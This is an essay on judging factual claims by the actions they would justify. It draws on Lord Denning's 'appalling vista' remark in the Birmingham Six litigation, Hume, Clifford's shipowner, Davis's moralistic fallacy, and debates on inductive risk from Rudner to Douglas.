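# Judging a factual claim by the actions it would justify

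## What the inference is and what it is confused with

An empirical claim is a claim about the world that evidence can support or undermine. People sometimes judge such a claim by the actions it would justify instead of by the evidence, concluding that it is false because they dislike those actions or true because they like them. This is the inverted inference. It is a form of the appeal to consequences, which David Hume condemned in the eighteenth century and which logic textbooks still list as a fallacy.

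The example that reference works like to quote comes from an English court. It is a messier example than its fame suggests.

### Lord Denning's "appalling vista"

On 21 November 1974 two bombs exploded in crowded pubs in Birmingham, killing 21 people and injuring 161. In August 1975 a jury convicted six Irishmen, later known as the Birmingham Six, of murder, and the trial judge, Mr Justice Bridge, sentenced them to life in prison. The case against them rested on their confessions. Lord Denning, the senior civil judge of the Court of Appeal, said in *Hunter and Others v Chief Constable of West Midlands* (1980) that without the confessions the police had too little evidence even to charge the men.

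The men said police officers had beaten and threatened them into confessing. Bridge heard evidence on this for eight days without the jury present, believed the police, and allowed the confessions as evidence. The jurors then heard the same allegations. Bridge told them to acquit if they thought the men's account might be true, and they convicted.

In 1977 the men sued the police for assault. The chief constables asked the courts to strike out the claims, which would end them before trial. One judge refused, but the Court of Appeal overruled him in January 1980. *Beware of judges employing rhetoric* (Green, 2023), a post on a legal blog, reprints the best-remembered passage of Denning's judgment, in which he considered what would follow if the civil trial went ahead. If the men lost, much time, money and worry would have been wasted. If they won, it would mean that the police had committed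 perjury and used violence and threats, that the confessions were involuntary, and that the convictions were wrong. The Home Secretary would then have to recommend a pardon or send the case back to the Court of Appeal. Denning called this "such an appalling vista" that every sensible person would say, "It cannot be right that these actions should go any further."

On 14 March 1991 the Court of Appeal quashed all six convictions. Lord Justice Lloyd told the men that the court was allowing their appeal in the light of fresh evidence (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Kenneth Baker, the Home Secretary, told the House of Commons that afternoon that this evidence was mostly forensic (Hansard, 1991). The judges did not declare the men innocent, because they had no power to do so, as the solicitors' association LCCSA noted in *R v McIlkenny* (1991). But Denning later admitted that he had been wrong about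 the six, and said that the police had "let us all down" (The Irish Times, *'Appalling vista' observation stuck*).

In fairness to Denning, he was deciding whether the men could ask a civil court to rule on the alleged police beatings after a criminal court had already done so, not whether the beatings had happened. Most of what he wrote concerns that question. He noted that the men had had a full hearing with leading counsel, that a jury had heard the same evidence and convicted them, and that a new trial was up to two years off, when witnesses would be describing events six or seven years old. His two legal grounds were estoppel, which stops a party from contesting a point that a court has already decided against him, and abuse of process, the power of a court to prevent misuse of its own procedure.

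His two colleagues agreed that the actions were an abuse of process. So did all five judges in the House of Lords in *Hunter v Chief Constable of the West Midlands Police and Others* (1981). Lord Diplock, who gave their reasons, did not rely on the "appalling vista". He held that the men were using a civil action to attack the final decision of a criminal court, that the proper way to attack it was an appeal, and that their "fresh" evidence had been available to them at the trial. The rule is still good law. The UK Supreme Court restated it in *Mueen-Uddin v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024), with the condition that the earlier proceedings must have been fair and must have given the claimant a full opportunity to contest the decision.

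A rule of that kind will shut out some true claims along with the false ones, and a judge who applies it need not believe that the claim in front of him is false. Denning said a party could reopen a decided issue by proving fraud or collusion, or by producing a new fact that entirely changed the case. An online digest, *McIlkenny v Chief Constable of the West Midlands*, quotes him on this, but according to its anonymous summary, the court refused to proceed because "the allegations were so serious they could not be believed". That would be a very clear example of the inverted inference, but Denning did not write it. In his sentence, he concludes that the actions should stop, not that the police were telling the truth.

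Even so, Denning's reasoning has a problem. If the police had lied, they had done so in 1975, and no court could change that in 1980. A trial could only reveal it. The chance that the men might win was therefore, on any ordinary view, the best reason to let the case go ahead, yet Denning counted it among the reasons to stop it. That requires a further assumption. He may have thought that police perjury on this scale was too dreadful to have happened, in which case he was making the inverted inference without stating it. Or he may have thought that the country was better off not finding out, which is a judgment about what to investigate, not about what happened. His words are consistent with both readings, though they fit the second better. Lord Steyn, dissenting in the House of Lords' *Regina v. Connor and another* (2004), quoted them as an example of an approach to possible miscarriages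 of justice that nobody would now find acceptable.

### The argument forwards and backwards

Denning saw a pardon at the end of the road. The argument for one, written out in full, goes like this.

1. *Factual claim.* Police officers used violence to get the confessions that put six men in prison.
2. *Means premise.* A pardon would release the men, and so end the harm. (In general, the means premise is the factual premise that a given action would in fact prevent or reduce the harm in question.)
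3. *Moral premise.* Ending their imprisonment is worth what a pardon would cost, including the damage to public trust in the police and the courts, and a pardon is a permissible way of ending it. (In general: preventing the harm is worth what the action costs and is permissible by that means.)
4. *Conclusion.* The Home Secretary ought to recommend a pardon.

The factual claim alone justifies no action, so someone could accept all of it and still oppose the pardon. A lawyer might think a pardon is the wrong means because only a court should undo a conviction. Someone else might think the standing of the courts matters more than the liberty of six people. That is an ugly opinion, but a person can hold it without being mistaken about the facts, because it rejects only the moral premise. The means premise can also be disputed, and evidence can settle it because it is an empirical claim. For example,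 a pardon does not release a prisoner whom the state is also holding on another charge.

Someone reasoning in reverse, from the action to the fact, would argue that if the police beat these men, the Home Secretary ought to pardon them. But a pardon, with everything it would concede, is unacceptable, so they would conclude that the police did not beat the men.

The opening "if" hides two premises. Write F for the factual claim, M for the means premise, V for the moral premise and A for the conclusion that the action is right. The forward argument needs all three premises:

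F and M and V, therefore A.

Someone who could show that A is false would have shown that at least one of F, M and V is false, but not which. To reject F in particular, they would need an independent reason for keeping M and V. People who argue this way seldom give one, because they have not noticed that their argument also depends on M and V.

The other trouble is that "unacceptable" does not mean "false". A pardon may humiliate a minister, be expensive and end his career, and he may owe it all the same. Nothing about F, M or V follows from A being unwelcome. (Some philosophers hold that an action which is really wrong, as opposed to unwelcome, can refute a premise that would justify it, but that is a different and better argument.) The mistake is easier to see outside the courts. A man finds a lump and tells himself that it cannot be cancer, because he could not face the operation. How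 bad the operation would be matters a great deal to whether he should have it, but it is not evidence about what the lump is.

The inference also has a positive form, from "that action is welcome" to "the claim is true". Imagine a campaigner in 1980 who wanted the police to tape-record their interviews. If officers had beaten confessions out of the Birmingham Six, that would be a strong argument for taping. He wants that argument, so he concludes that the officers did it. This version has an additional gap, because even if taping is the right policy, it may be right for reasons unrelated to these six men. In fact, the government introduced taping before the court had quashed any of their convictions, and Baker could list it among the reforms already made when he spoke to the Commons in 1991.

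The campaigner would also have come closer to the truth than Denning did. Bad inferences sometimes reach true conclusions. But he would have wanted tape recorders just as much if the police had behaved perfectly, so his wanting them was not evidence of how the police had behaved.

### An argument and two ways of coming to believe

Three terms turn up constantly in discussions of this mistake, often as though they meant the same thing.

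*Appeal to consequences* is the standard name for arguing that a claim is true or false because its consequences are good or bad. It is broader than the inverted inference, because not every consequence is an action the claim would justify. In Denning's list, the men's claim would justify the pardon, while the perjury is something that would already have happened if the claim were true. An appeal to consequences can also rely on the effects of believing the claim, as when someone argues that there must be a life after death because the belief comforts the bereaved.

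*Wishful thinking* is believing something because one wants it to be true. It need not involve any argument. For example, a policeman's brother who has never looked at the case is certain that the force would not do such a thing, because he could not bear it if they had.

*Motivated reasoning* is searching for and weighing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach. Unlike the brother, the motivated reasoner does look at the case. Suppose he wants the police to be blameless and reads the statements of the prison officers, who told their governor that the six men already had bruises when they arrived from police custody. He points out that the prison officers were themselves suspected of beating the men and had good reason to blame someone else. This is a fair point (fourteen of them later stood trial for assault, and a jury acquitted them all), but he does not ask what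 reasons the police officers had for their denials. His mistake is questioning the motives of only one side, even though each step he took may be sound.

An appeal to consequences is a form of argument, which anyone can check without knowing who made it or why. Wishful thinking and motivated reasoning are ways of arriving at a belief, and identifying them requires knowing something about the believer. A barrister may press an appeal to consequences on a jury without being moved by it, and a motivated reasoner may cite only photographs and medical reports and never mention consequences. Catching someone in wishful thinking therefore does not show that his belief is false, and a bad argument does not prove that the person making it was led by a wish. Anyone can test the logic of Denning's paragraph, but no one can establish from the printed judgment what he was thinking when he wrote it.

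### Three sound inferences that look like it

Plenty of good reasoning also starts from what would follow if a claim were true. It differs from the inverted inference in how the reasoner uses that consequence.

In a *reductio ad absurdum*, a person assumes a claim, derives something false from it, and rejects the claim. If there were a largest whole number, adding one to it would give a larger one, so there is no largest whole number. The consequence has to be false, either because it contradicts itself or because it contradicts something already established. If the men's account had put one officer in Morecambe and Birmingham at the same moment, it could not have been right as it stood, however much anyone hoped for their release. The word "absurd" is ambiguous. People who call it absurd to suppose that the police fabricated a murder case may mean that the supposition conflicts with known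 facts, or only that they find it intolerable. The first would be a reductio if they could produce the facts.

*Testing a hypothesis by its predictions* works in much the same way, with less finality. If the police punched these men in the face before Monday 25 November, their faces should have been marked in court that morning. Lord Diplock reviewed the evidence in the House of Lords. Photographs taken the day before showed no injury to Hunter's face, at least to an untrained eye, and nobody in a full courtroom noticed any mark on any of the six except one black eye, which the man had said came from a fall. Later that week, after the men had been in prison, their injuries were obvious to everyone. This was evidence against blows to the face in police custody, for the prisoners' families as much as for the police.

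It was not conclusive evidence, though. A failed prediction lowers one's credence in the hypothesis (degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) by an amount that depends on how sure the prediction was. Men can be beaten on the body without any marks showing on the face or neck. Some of the six did complain to the duty solicitors that morning and pointed to scratches on their chests, and their medical expert later claimed to find signs of earlier injury in those same photographs. The form of reasoning was sound, but a careful person could still have reached the wrong answer by using it.

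The inference is most easily confused with *judging a policy by its results*. Someone might argue that the council should adopt a lower speed limit because it would save lives and have few drawbacks. This is not a fallacy, because the conclusion is about what to do, and an action's likely effects are reasons for or against doing it. The rule against attacking a criminal verdict in a civil court rests on this sort of reasoning, and so does the rule at issue in *Connor*, the 2004 case in which Lord Steyn dissented. The court had to decide whether evidence of what jurors said to one another in the jury room could ever be heard after the verdict, even evidence that they convicted a man because of his race. The majority kept such evidence out. On Steyn's account, they accepted that some dubious verdicts would stand, and thought this tolerable for the sake of protecting the jury system. He thought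 the harm too great. Neither he nor the majority argued that jurors must be free of prejudice because it would be inconvenient if they weren't. Both accepted that bad verdicts were possible, and they disagreed about whether the policy's benefits justified letting them stand.

The step from this to the inverted inference is easy to miss. "An inquiry would damage confidence in the police, so there should be no inquiry" is an argument about policy, and its merit depends on the damage and on what the inquiry might put right. "So there is nothing to find" is a claim about the past, which the damage to confidence does not support. When the Court of Appeal struck out the six men's actions in January 1980, it closed one way of testing their account of what had happened in the police stations, but did not make that account any less likely.

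## The view that consequences have no bearing on truth

Most philosophers and logic textbooks hold that how welcome a claim's consequences are has no bearing on whether it is true. On this view, Denning could have been right about every consequence he listed and still have learned nothing about the police. David Hume gave the classic statement of this view, and he had a personal interest in it because he was about to defend a doctrine that many people thought dangerous.

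### Dangerous opinions and absurd ones

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume defended the doctrine of necessity, which holds that human actions follow from motives, character and circumstances as regularly as other events follow from their causes. An obvious worry is that nobody could then blame a thief for stealing. Before answering this objection, Hume criticized the kind of argument it relies on. He wrote that no way of arguing in philosophy is more common, or more blameworthy, than trying to refute a hypothesis by its danger to religion and morality. He held that an opinion is certainly false if it leads to absurdities, but that being dangerous doesn't prove it false, and that appeals to danger only make an opponent hateful.

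Hume still answered the worry that his doctrine of necessity would harm morality. He argued that we blame people less for what they do in ignorance or in haste because those acts reveal little about their lasting character. An act with no cause in a person's character would reveal nothing about it, so blame depends on necessity. If this argument is right, the doctrine is harmless, but that does not show that it is true.

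The distinction between absurd and dangerous consequences is harder to apply than to state, as an objection that Hume gives to an imagined opponent a few pages later shows. If every action has a necessary cause, the opponent argues, the chain of causes runs back to the Creator. Either no human act is wicked, since each has so good a cause, or the Creator shares the guilt for all of them. Both conclusions are "absurd and impious", so the doctrine must be false. Hume had just ruled out objections like impiety, but not absurdity. For someone with good grounds for believing in a perfect God, a doctrine that makes God guilty contradicts a known truth, so the argument is a reductio. For anyone else, it shows only that the doctrine is shocking. Hume replied to the claim that no act is wicked by saying that no theory of the universe changes how a robbed man feels about the robber. He called the question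 of God's guilt a mystery beyond human reason. He did not accuse this opponent of using the blameworthy method.

Later writers have also confused the two. *Refuting a Standpoint by Appealing to Its Outcomes* finds the confusion among legal authors and in modern work on argumentation, where some examples offered as reductio ad absurdum are really arguments from bad results. The fallacy's Latin name, *argumentum ad consequentiam*, adds to the confusion. *Consequentia* can mean what comes after something in time or what follows from it logically, according to ICAR's *Ad consequentiam*, an entry in a French dictionary of argumentation.

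### How good advice turns into a fallacy

Arguing from consequences was an accepted method long before it was called a fallacy. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* recommends it to speakers urging people towards or away from something. For example, education makes people wise but also makes others envy them, so a speaker can argue for or against it. Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument who wrote a history of the *ad consequentiam* in 1999, later discussed this passage. His *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* (2009) gives the negative form roughly as follows: if someone does A, bad consequences will plausibly follow, so nobody should do A. A doctor reasonably argues this way when telling a patient to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure.

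In that form, A is an action. The fallacy is to replace the action with a factual claim, as in arguing that because people would die if a well were poisoned, it is not poisoned.

Nicholas Rescher's 1964 logic textbook warned students against this mistake with an example that Walton calls the classic case. Someone argues that the United States had justice on its side in the Mexican war because questioning this is unpatriotic and would comfort the country's enemies. The claim is partly moral, but the argument would be no better if it were about who fired first. Walton says the premises support a different conclusion, that people should not question the war's justice in public. In wartime that might even be sensible advice. The arguer has shifted from discussing what is true to discussing what to do, which is easy to miss because both conclusions favour the same side.

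In another of Walton's examples, someone argues that the jury should find the defendant guilty because there will be riots if it acquits him. The threat of riots is a good reason to put more police outside the court, but it has nothing to do with whether he committed the crime.

### The shipowner

People seldom argue that badly, at least aloud. William Clifford, an English mathematician, was more interested in the person who reaches the convenient answer without stating a bad argument for it. He read a paper on the subject to the Metaphysical Society in London in 1876. Bivona reports in *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876* that the published version drew sharp criticism from Matthew Arnold, among others. The Spectator remarked in January 1877 on its "much unction and more eloquence".

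In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in a ship he knows is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He has heard doubts about whether it is seaworthy, and they make him unhappy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He talks himself out of the doubts by telling himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will surely protect families leaving their country in search of a better life, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe, watches it leave with a light heart, and collects the insurance when it sinks.

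The owner's dislike of the cost of an overhaul affects which considerations he looks for and when he stops looking, which makes this motivated reasoning as well as wishful thinking. If he had been buying the ship, he would have wanted someone to look at the hull. He never argues that the ship must be sound because the overhaul costs too much, and he would probably have seen through that argument. One of the considerations he does use is real evidence, since a ship that has survived many storms has shown that she can survive them. But the same voyages had also worn her out, and he counted them only as evidence that she was sound.

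Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. His sincerity is no excuse, because he had no right to believe "on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that if the ship had been sound and had made this voyage and many others safely, the owner's guilt would be reduced by "not one jot", since what matters is how he came by the belief, not whether it turned out to be true. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2022) interprets Clifford's "evidence" as the experience and reasoning that bear on whether a belief is true. The safe arrival could not have been part of the owner's evidence, because it had not happened yet.

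Many people will still feel that an owner whose passengers drowned did something worse than one whose passengers arrived, and Clifford may be wrong that the two are equally to blame. But his point about belief still holds, because a lucky arrival cannot make the owner's earlier reasoning good.

A second story in the essay is closer to the positive form of the inverted inference. Some islanders form a society to agitate against a minority religion, whose members they accuse of stealing children to convert them. They attack respected citizens by name and try to ruin their careers. A commission then finds the accused innocent, on evidence the agitators could easily have obtained. Clifford blames the agitators' "prejudice and passion", and he would blame them just as much if a better inquiry later found the accused guilty. He doesn't say what they wanted, but presumably they believed the charges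 partly because the charges would justify an attack they were already keen to make.

One might object that the owner's belief harmed nobody and that his fault was letting the ship sail, since he could have felt certain and still had it examined. Clifford agrees that the owner had a duty to have it examined, but doubts that he could have done this well, because nobody who already believes one answer, or wants to, can inquire as fairly as someone in real doubt. He adds that careless belief makes a person more credulous and his neighbours more willing to deceive him. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

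That last defence is itself an argument from consequences, but a legitimate one, because it concerns a habit people can choose to cultivate or resist, not whether a particular ship is sound. Clifford's rule is also stricter than Hume's point requires. One can accept that the price of an overhaul is no evidence about a hull and still think, as William James argued in reply to Clifford twenty years later, that people may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence. In practice, the rule is less paralysing than it sounds, because Clifford says it is often our duty to act on probabilities that don't justify belief. The owner's doubts were reason enough to overhaul the ship, even if he wasn't convinced she was rotten.

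### Why the price of an overhaul is not evidence

Clifford explains what is wrong with the owner, but not why the cost of the work has no evidential weight at all. The simplest reason is that the state of the hull comes first and the bill comes afterwards, if the owner orders the work. For a fact E to be evidence of rot, it has to be more probable if the hull is rotten than if it is sound. In terms of odds:

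odds of rot, given E = (odds of rot before E) × P(E if rotten) / P(E if sound)

Suppose one in four ships of this age and record is rotten, so the odds that this ship is rotten are 1 to 3. Let E be the fact that an overhaul costs £2,000. If the yard charges every ship of that size the same, the owner faces the same bill whether his hull is rotten or sound, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 3. His dislike of paying doesn't change the odds either, because he would dislike it just as much in both cases.

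Sometimes the fraction is not 1. If a shipwright who has been inside the hull quotes £5,000 instead of the usual £2,000, the price is evidence of rot, because he set it after seeing the timbers. The price is also evidence about whether the owner will order the work, since people tend to avoid expense. And if the owner had good grounds to trust in a Providence that never lets emigrant families drown, the horror of a sinking would be a reason to expect that it won't happen. Each of these exceptions depends on a factual link between how good or bad something is and what is true. That link needs its own evidence, and the evidence for such a Providence is poor, because emigrant ships did sink.

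Consequences can also affect how far to trust a witness. A shipwright who earns his living from overhauls might say that a hull was rotten even if it wasn't. This interest weakens his word as evidence of rot, but doesn't make it evidence that the hull is sound.

Judging by consequences also leads people who want different things to opposite conclusions. The owner, who would pay for the overhaul, concludes that the ship is sound, while the yard that would be paid for the work concludes that she is rotten. They are judging the same hull, so one of them must be wrong. The method can also make one person contradict himself. If the insurer offers on Tuesday to pay for the overhaul and new sails, an owner who reasons this way must conclude that the ship he called sound on Monday was already rotten then.

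People who weigh evidence honestly also disagree, especially if they start with different credences, but a survey of the hull will usually bring them closer together. It cannot do that for people who judge the ship's soundness by the repair bill. A good person would want the ship to be sound for the emigrants' sake, and would want this just as much if it were rotten, so counting only good people's wishes does not help either.

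The method also ruins the decision it is supposed to help with. Suppose the owner, crudely, values the loss of the ship and her passengers at £100,000, and let *p* be the probability of a sinking that the overhaul would prevent. The overhaul is worth its price if

*p* × £100,000 > £2,000,

that is, if *p* is above 2 per cent. The price already has its proper place in this sum, on the right-hand side. If the owner also lets the price push *p* down to zero, he counts it twice. The left-hand side is then zero however many people are on board, and he will refuse even a £10 repair that he would gladly have paid for if he had known the state of the hull.

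This reasoning is also circular. An overhaul is worth the money only if the ship is rotten, so the owner has to know the ship's condition before he can judge the overhaul. He cannot first decide that the overhaul is unacceptable and then infer that the ship is sound. Some actions are wrong whatever the facts are, and judging those isn't circular, but anyone who thinks an action is wrong in this way can refuse it without denying any fact.

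### When justice seems to depend on a fact

The inference is more tempting when justice is at stake than when a bill is. In a 1978 editorial, *Nature* suggested that society might need a code to protect it from dangerous knowledge, like the codes that protect medical research subjects. The critic George Steiner had raised the subject in a lecture. He singled out the heritability of intelligence as an especially difficult case, and suggested that proof of inherited differences in ability between ethnic groups might be impossible to reconcile with human justice.

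Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, answered in *Nature* that March with "The Moralistic Fallacy", which *Storm Over Biology* (Davis, 1986) reprints. He pointed out that medical codes restrict dangerous procedures, not knowledge that someone might misuse. He argued that science discovers the facts of nature and does not create them, so they will still determine whether our predictions come true even if nobody is allowed to look for them. Blocking an area of inquiry on moral grounds stops our knowledge of that area from changing, and he called this an attempt to derive an "is" from an "ought". He named it the moralistic fallacy because it reverses the naturalistic fallacy, the inference from what is to what ought to be.

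The name suits anyone who argues that people ought to be equal in ability and therefore are, but it suits Davis's own target less well. A person who wants to stop a line of research may have no opinion about what it would find, or may fear the worst. Such a person is proposing a policy about inquiry, as Denning was on the more charitable reading, and the policy should be judged by its harms and benefits. Davis discussed these too, arguing for example that a ban on all cell biology that might bring human cloning nearer would seriously impair cancer research. This is a better argument than the charge of fallacy, which applies only when people stop research on a question and then treat it as if it had been answered the way they hoped.

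Davis advised resting racial justice "on grounds of moral conviction" instead of on factual assumptions that research might overturn. In the terms used for the Birmingham case, his advice was that the moral premise should not depend on the factual claim. If we owe people equal treatment because they are people, no finding about average abilities can remove that obligation, and nobody has to reject such a finding in advance to protect it. The argument does not require that the differences exist. Davis was not neutral (in the same book he accuses medical schools of lowering their standards to fill minority quotas), but the argument doesn't depend on his politics.

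Like Hume, he also argued on his opponents' terms. He argued that genetics had weakened racism by showing how much people vary within each race and how far the races overlap, so nobody can infer an individual's capacities from his ethnic group. If he is right, that is a reason to welcome genetics, but it is not evidence that its findings are true.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

The owner's confidence did not make his ship any sounder. But some beliefs affect the thing they are about, and these look like an exception to the view.

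A bank might owe its depositors £100 million, hold £10 million in cash and have lent out the rest. On an ordinary day it can pay everyone who asks to withdraw money. If the depositors come to believe that it will fail by Friday, they will all ask at once. The cash will run out, the bank will have to sell its loans in a hurry for less than they are worth, and it may well fail, even though it would have survived if nobody had worried.

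In a bank run, believing that the bank will fail can help cause it to fail, because of what depositors do as a result. A depositor who wants to know what will happen by Friday should find out how many other people are worried, how much cash is left and whether the central bank will lend more. A queue outside the door is evidence because the people in it are withdrawing cash. The amount she stands to lose isn't evidence, so if she has her life savings in the bank and her neighbour has £5 there, and they know the same things about it, they should have the same credence that it will fail.

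A finance minister who announces that a bank is safe may have good reason to expect it to survive, if he has good reason to expect people to believe him. His expectation is a forecast about the effects of his speech, and events can prove it wrong. If he instead expects the bank to survive because a collapse would be terrible, he is making the inverted inference. The speech also cannot change whether the bank was solvent before he gave it.

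A belief can also help make itself false. If the shipowner had believed that his ship would sink on its next voyage, he might have repaired it, and it might have arrived safely. His belief would have changed the outcome only by leading him to make the repairs.

A climber who has to jump a gap is a harder case, because his own belief affects whether he succeeds. Suppose he has a 90 per cent chance of getting across if he expects to succeed, and a 30 per cent chance if he expects to fall, because doubt makes him hesitate. These figures depend on his jumping ability and his nerves, and he could estimate them from practice jumps over safe ground. His wish to live is not evidence for either figure, since he would wish just as strongly to clear a gap three times as wide, where confidence would not help.

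But the evidence doesn't settle which belief he should hold. A credence of 0.9 is accurate if he is confident, and 0.3 is accurate if he is doubtful, so each belief fits the evidence once he holds it. Wanting to live is a good reason to make himself confident, just as it is a good reason to tighten his bootlaces. So consequences can properly influence which belief he ends up with, even though they are not evidence that he will get across.

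The evidence supports the jumper's confidence only up to a point. Suppose that complete certainty would raise his chance of success to 92 per cent. Certainty would then be useful to him, and he might have a practical reason to want it, but it would not be accurate, because he would still expect to fall eight times in a hundred such jumps.

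## The view that consequences set how much evidence is needed

Evidence rarely removes all doubt, so anyone who wants to rely on a claim has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Many philosophers of science hold that people should require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. They can still agree with Hume that a dangerous conclusion may be true.

### Rudner's argument

The classic statement of this view is Richard Rudner's 1953 paper *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (*qua* means "in the role of"). Rudner, a philosopher, argued that ethical judgments are part of scientific work itself. He thought the usual arguments for this were weak. They point out that scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices like everyone else. But a critic can answer that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that prejudice is a fault good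 scientists try to keep out of their results.

Rudner argued instead from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of "serious".

Rudner says we would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient before accepting that hypothesis, because a mistake could kill people. We would not need to be as sure that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Heather Douglas gives part of the answer in *Rejecting the Ideal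 of Value-Free Science*. Several physicists had realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was infinitesimally small. The horror of that outcome was an excellent reason to do the calculation, but it did not enter into the calculation itself.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence *inductive risk*. In his account, as described by Douglas (2000) in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, a scientist may accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. Deciding how strict a rule for accepting hypotheses should be requires value judgments about how good or bad each of these outcomes is. But Hempel also held that a value judgment is not evidence for or against a hypothesis.

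### Calculating the bar

Anyone who can put rough figures on how bad each kind of mistake is can work out how sure they need to be. Suppose an inspector has to decide whether to withdraw a batch of the drug, and let *p* be his credence that the batch is dangerous. Let F be how much worse it is to withdraw a harmless batch (a false alarm) than to sell it, and let M be how much worse it is to sell a dangerous batch (a missed danger) than to withdraw it. (F and M here are not the premises of the Birmingham argument.)

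If he withdraws the batch, he has made a mistake only if it is harmless, so his expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F. If he sells it, his expected cost is *p* × M. Withdrawing is better when

(1 − *p*) × F < *p* × M.

Adding *p* × F to both sides gives F < *p* × (F + M), so he should withdraw the batch when

*p* > F / (F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01. At the buckle factory, scrapping a good batch might cost 99 and selling a defective one might cost 1, because a few customers will want their money back. The threshold would then be 99/100, or 0.99.

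If both inspectors have a credence of 0.2 that their batch is bad, the first should withdraw the drug and the second should sell the buckles. The consequences of a mistake determine what each inspector should do, but don't change either one's credence.

The drug inspector still thinks there is a four in five chance that the batch is harmless, and he would take a small bet at even odds that it is. He has acted as though the batch were dangerous without believing that it is. In the same way, someone can favour precautions towards animals that may be sentient without believing that they are.

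The formula gives the shipowner the same 2 per cent threshold as before, with F at £2,000 and M at £98,000 (the loss minus the cost of preventing it).

Someone who dislikes a remedy can legitimately express that dislike through F, because F includes the harm the remedy does when nobody needs it. A larger F means more evidence is needed, and other people can dispute the size of F without disputing the evidence. The means premise can be accounted for through M, which includes only the harm that the action would have prevented. If patients have already taken most of the drug, withdrawing the rest prevents less harm, so M is smaller and more evidence is needed.

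A rule can also give possible losses too much weight. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case. A drug inspector who applied it directly to his choice would withdraw every batch, however good the evidence that it was safe, because the worst possible loss is 1 if he withdraws the batch and 99 if he sells it. The buckle inspector would never scrap anything. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that each person who follows this rule acts as if the world were as bad as possible for him in particular, which presupposes that nature is very sensitive to human likes and dislikes. Jeffrey accepted that it is sometimes wise to be as cautious as possible, but said that nobody had explained when.

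### Jeffrey's reply to Rudner

Jeffrey mainly argued against the idea that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus, which a doctor wants for children and a vet wants for pet monkeys. Suppose, for illustration, that tests leave a 2 per cent chance that the batch is bad, and that the doctor should reject it if that chance is above 0.1 per cent and the vet if it is above 10 per cent. Then the doctor should reject the batch and the vet should use it.

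A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe will give one of the vaccine's users the wrong advice. Always applying the strictest standard of evidence doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for her purpose. The problem is worse for a general scientific law, since people will rely on it in countless situations where the harm from a mistake would vary widely. Jeffrey concluded that a scientist should report how probable the hypothesis is and leave each user to decide whether that is probable enough.

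This division of labour suits the threshold formula, because the scientist supplies *p* and the user supplies F and M. But Jeffrey admitted that it had serious difficulties. There was no satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities, such a theory would be hard to use in practice, and real science is nothing like this. For example, textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving the probability that they are true.

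Rudner had also answered the proposal in advance. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough to accept it. Jeffrey replied that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. He seems right that a person can have a credence of 0.2 without first accepting a theory about that credence. But a scientist who publishes a figure has decided to stop checking it, which can be a bad decision if the figure is wrong and people rely on it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

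Douglas has a more concrete reason for doubting that scientists can leave all such decisions to others. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Robert Squire re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The number of female rats judged to have liver tumours changed each time, although nobody had repeated the experiment.

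| Dioxin per day (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The 1990 pathologists disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote. As Douglas points out, calling every borderline slide cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and lead to needless regulation, while calling them all harmless will make it look safer than it is and may harm public health. Maine relaxed its rules based on the 1990 count. Nobody can report a probability until somebody has classified the slides. Concealing which rats had received dioxin would have helped, but at the two higher doses other liver damage revealed which ones had.

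In all three counts, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than rats given no dioxin. Dioxin therefore looked dangerous at those doses whichever count was used, although the pathologists' judgment calls affected how dangerous it looked.

If caution affects how evidence is counted, the harm of missing a danger can be taken into account twice. Suppose a pathologist examining livers sees 15 clear tumours and 10 doubtful ones, and reports 25 to be on the safe side. A regulator takes 25 as the evidence and, because he also worries about public health, applies a low threshold. Both have now allowed for the harm of a missed danger, and her allowance has raised his credence for a reason unrelated to the condition of the livers. If she had reported 15 clear tumours and 10 doubtful ones, he could have made the allowance himself.

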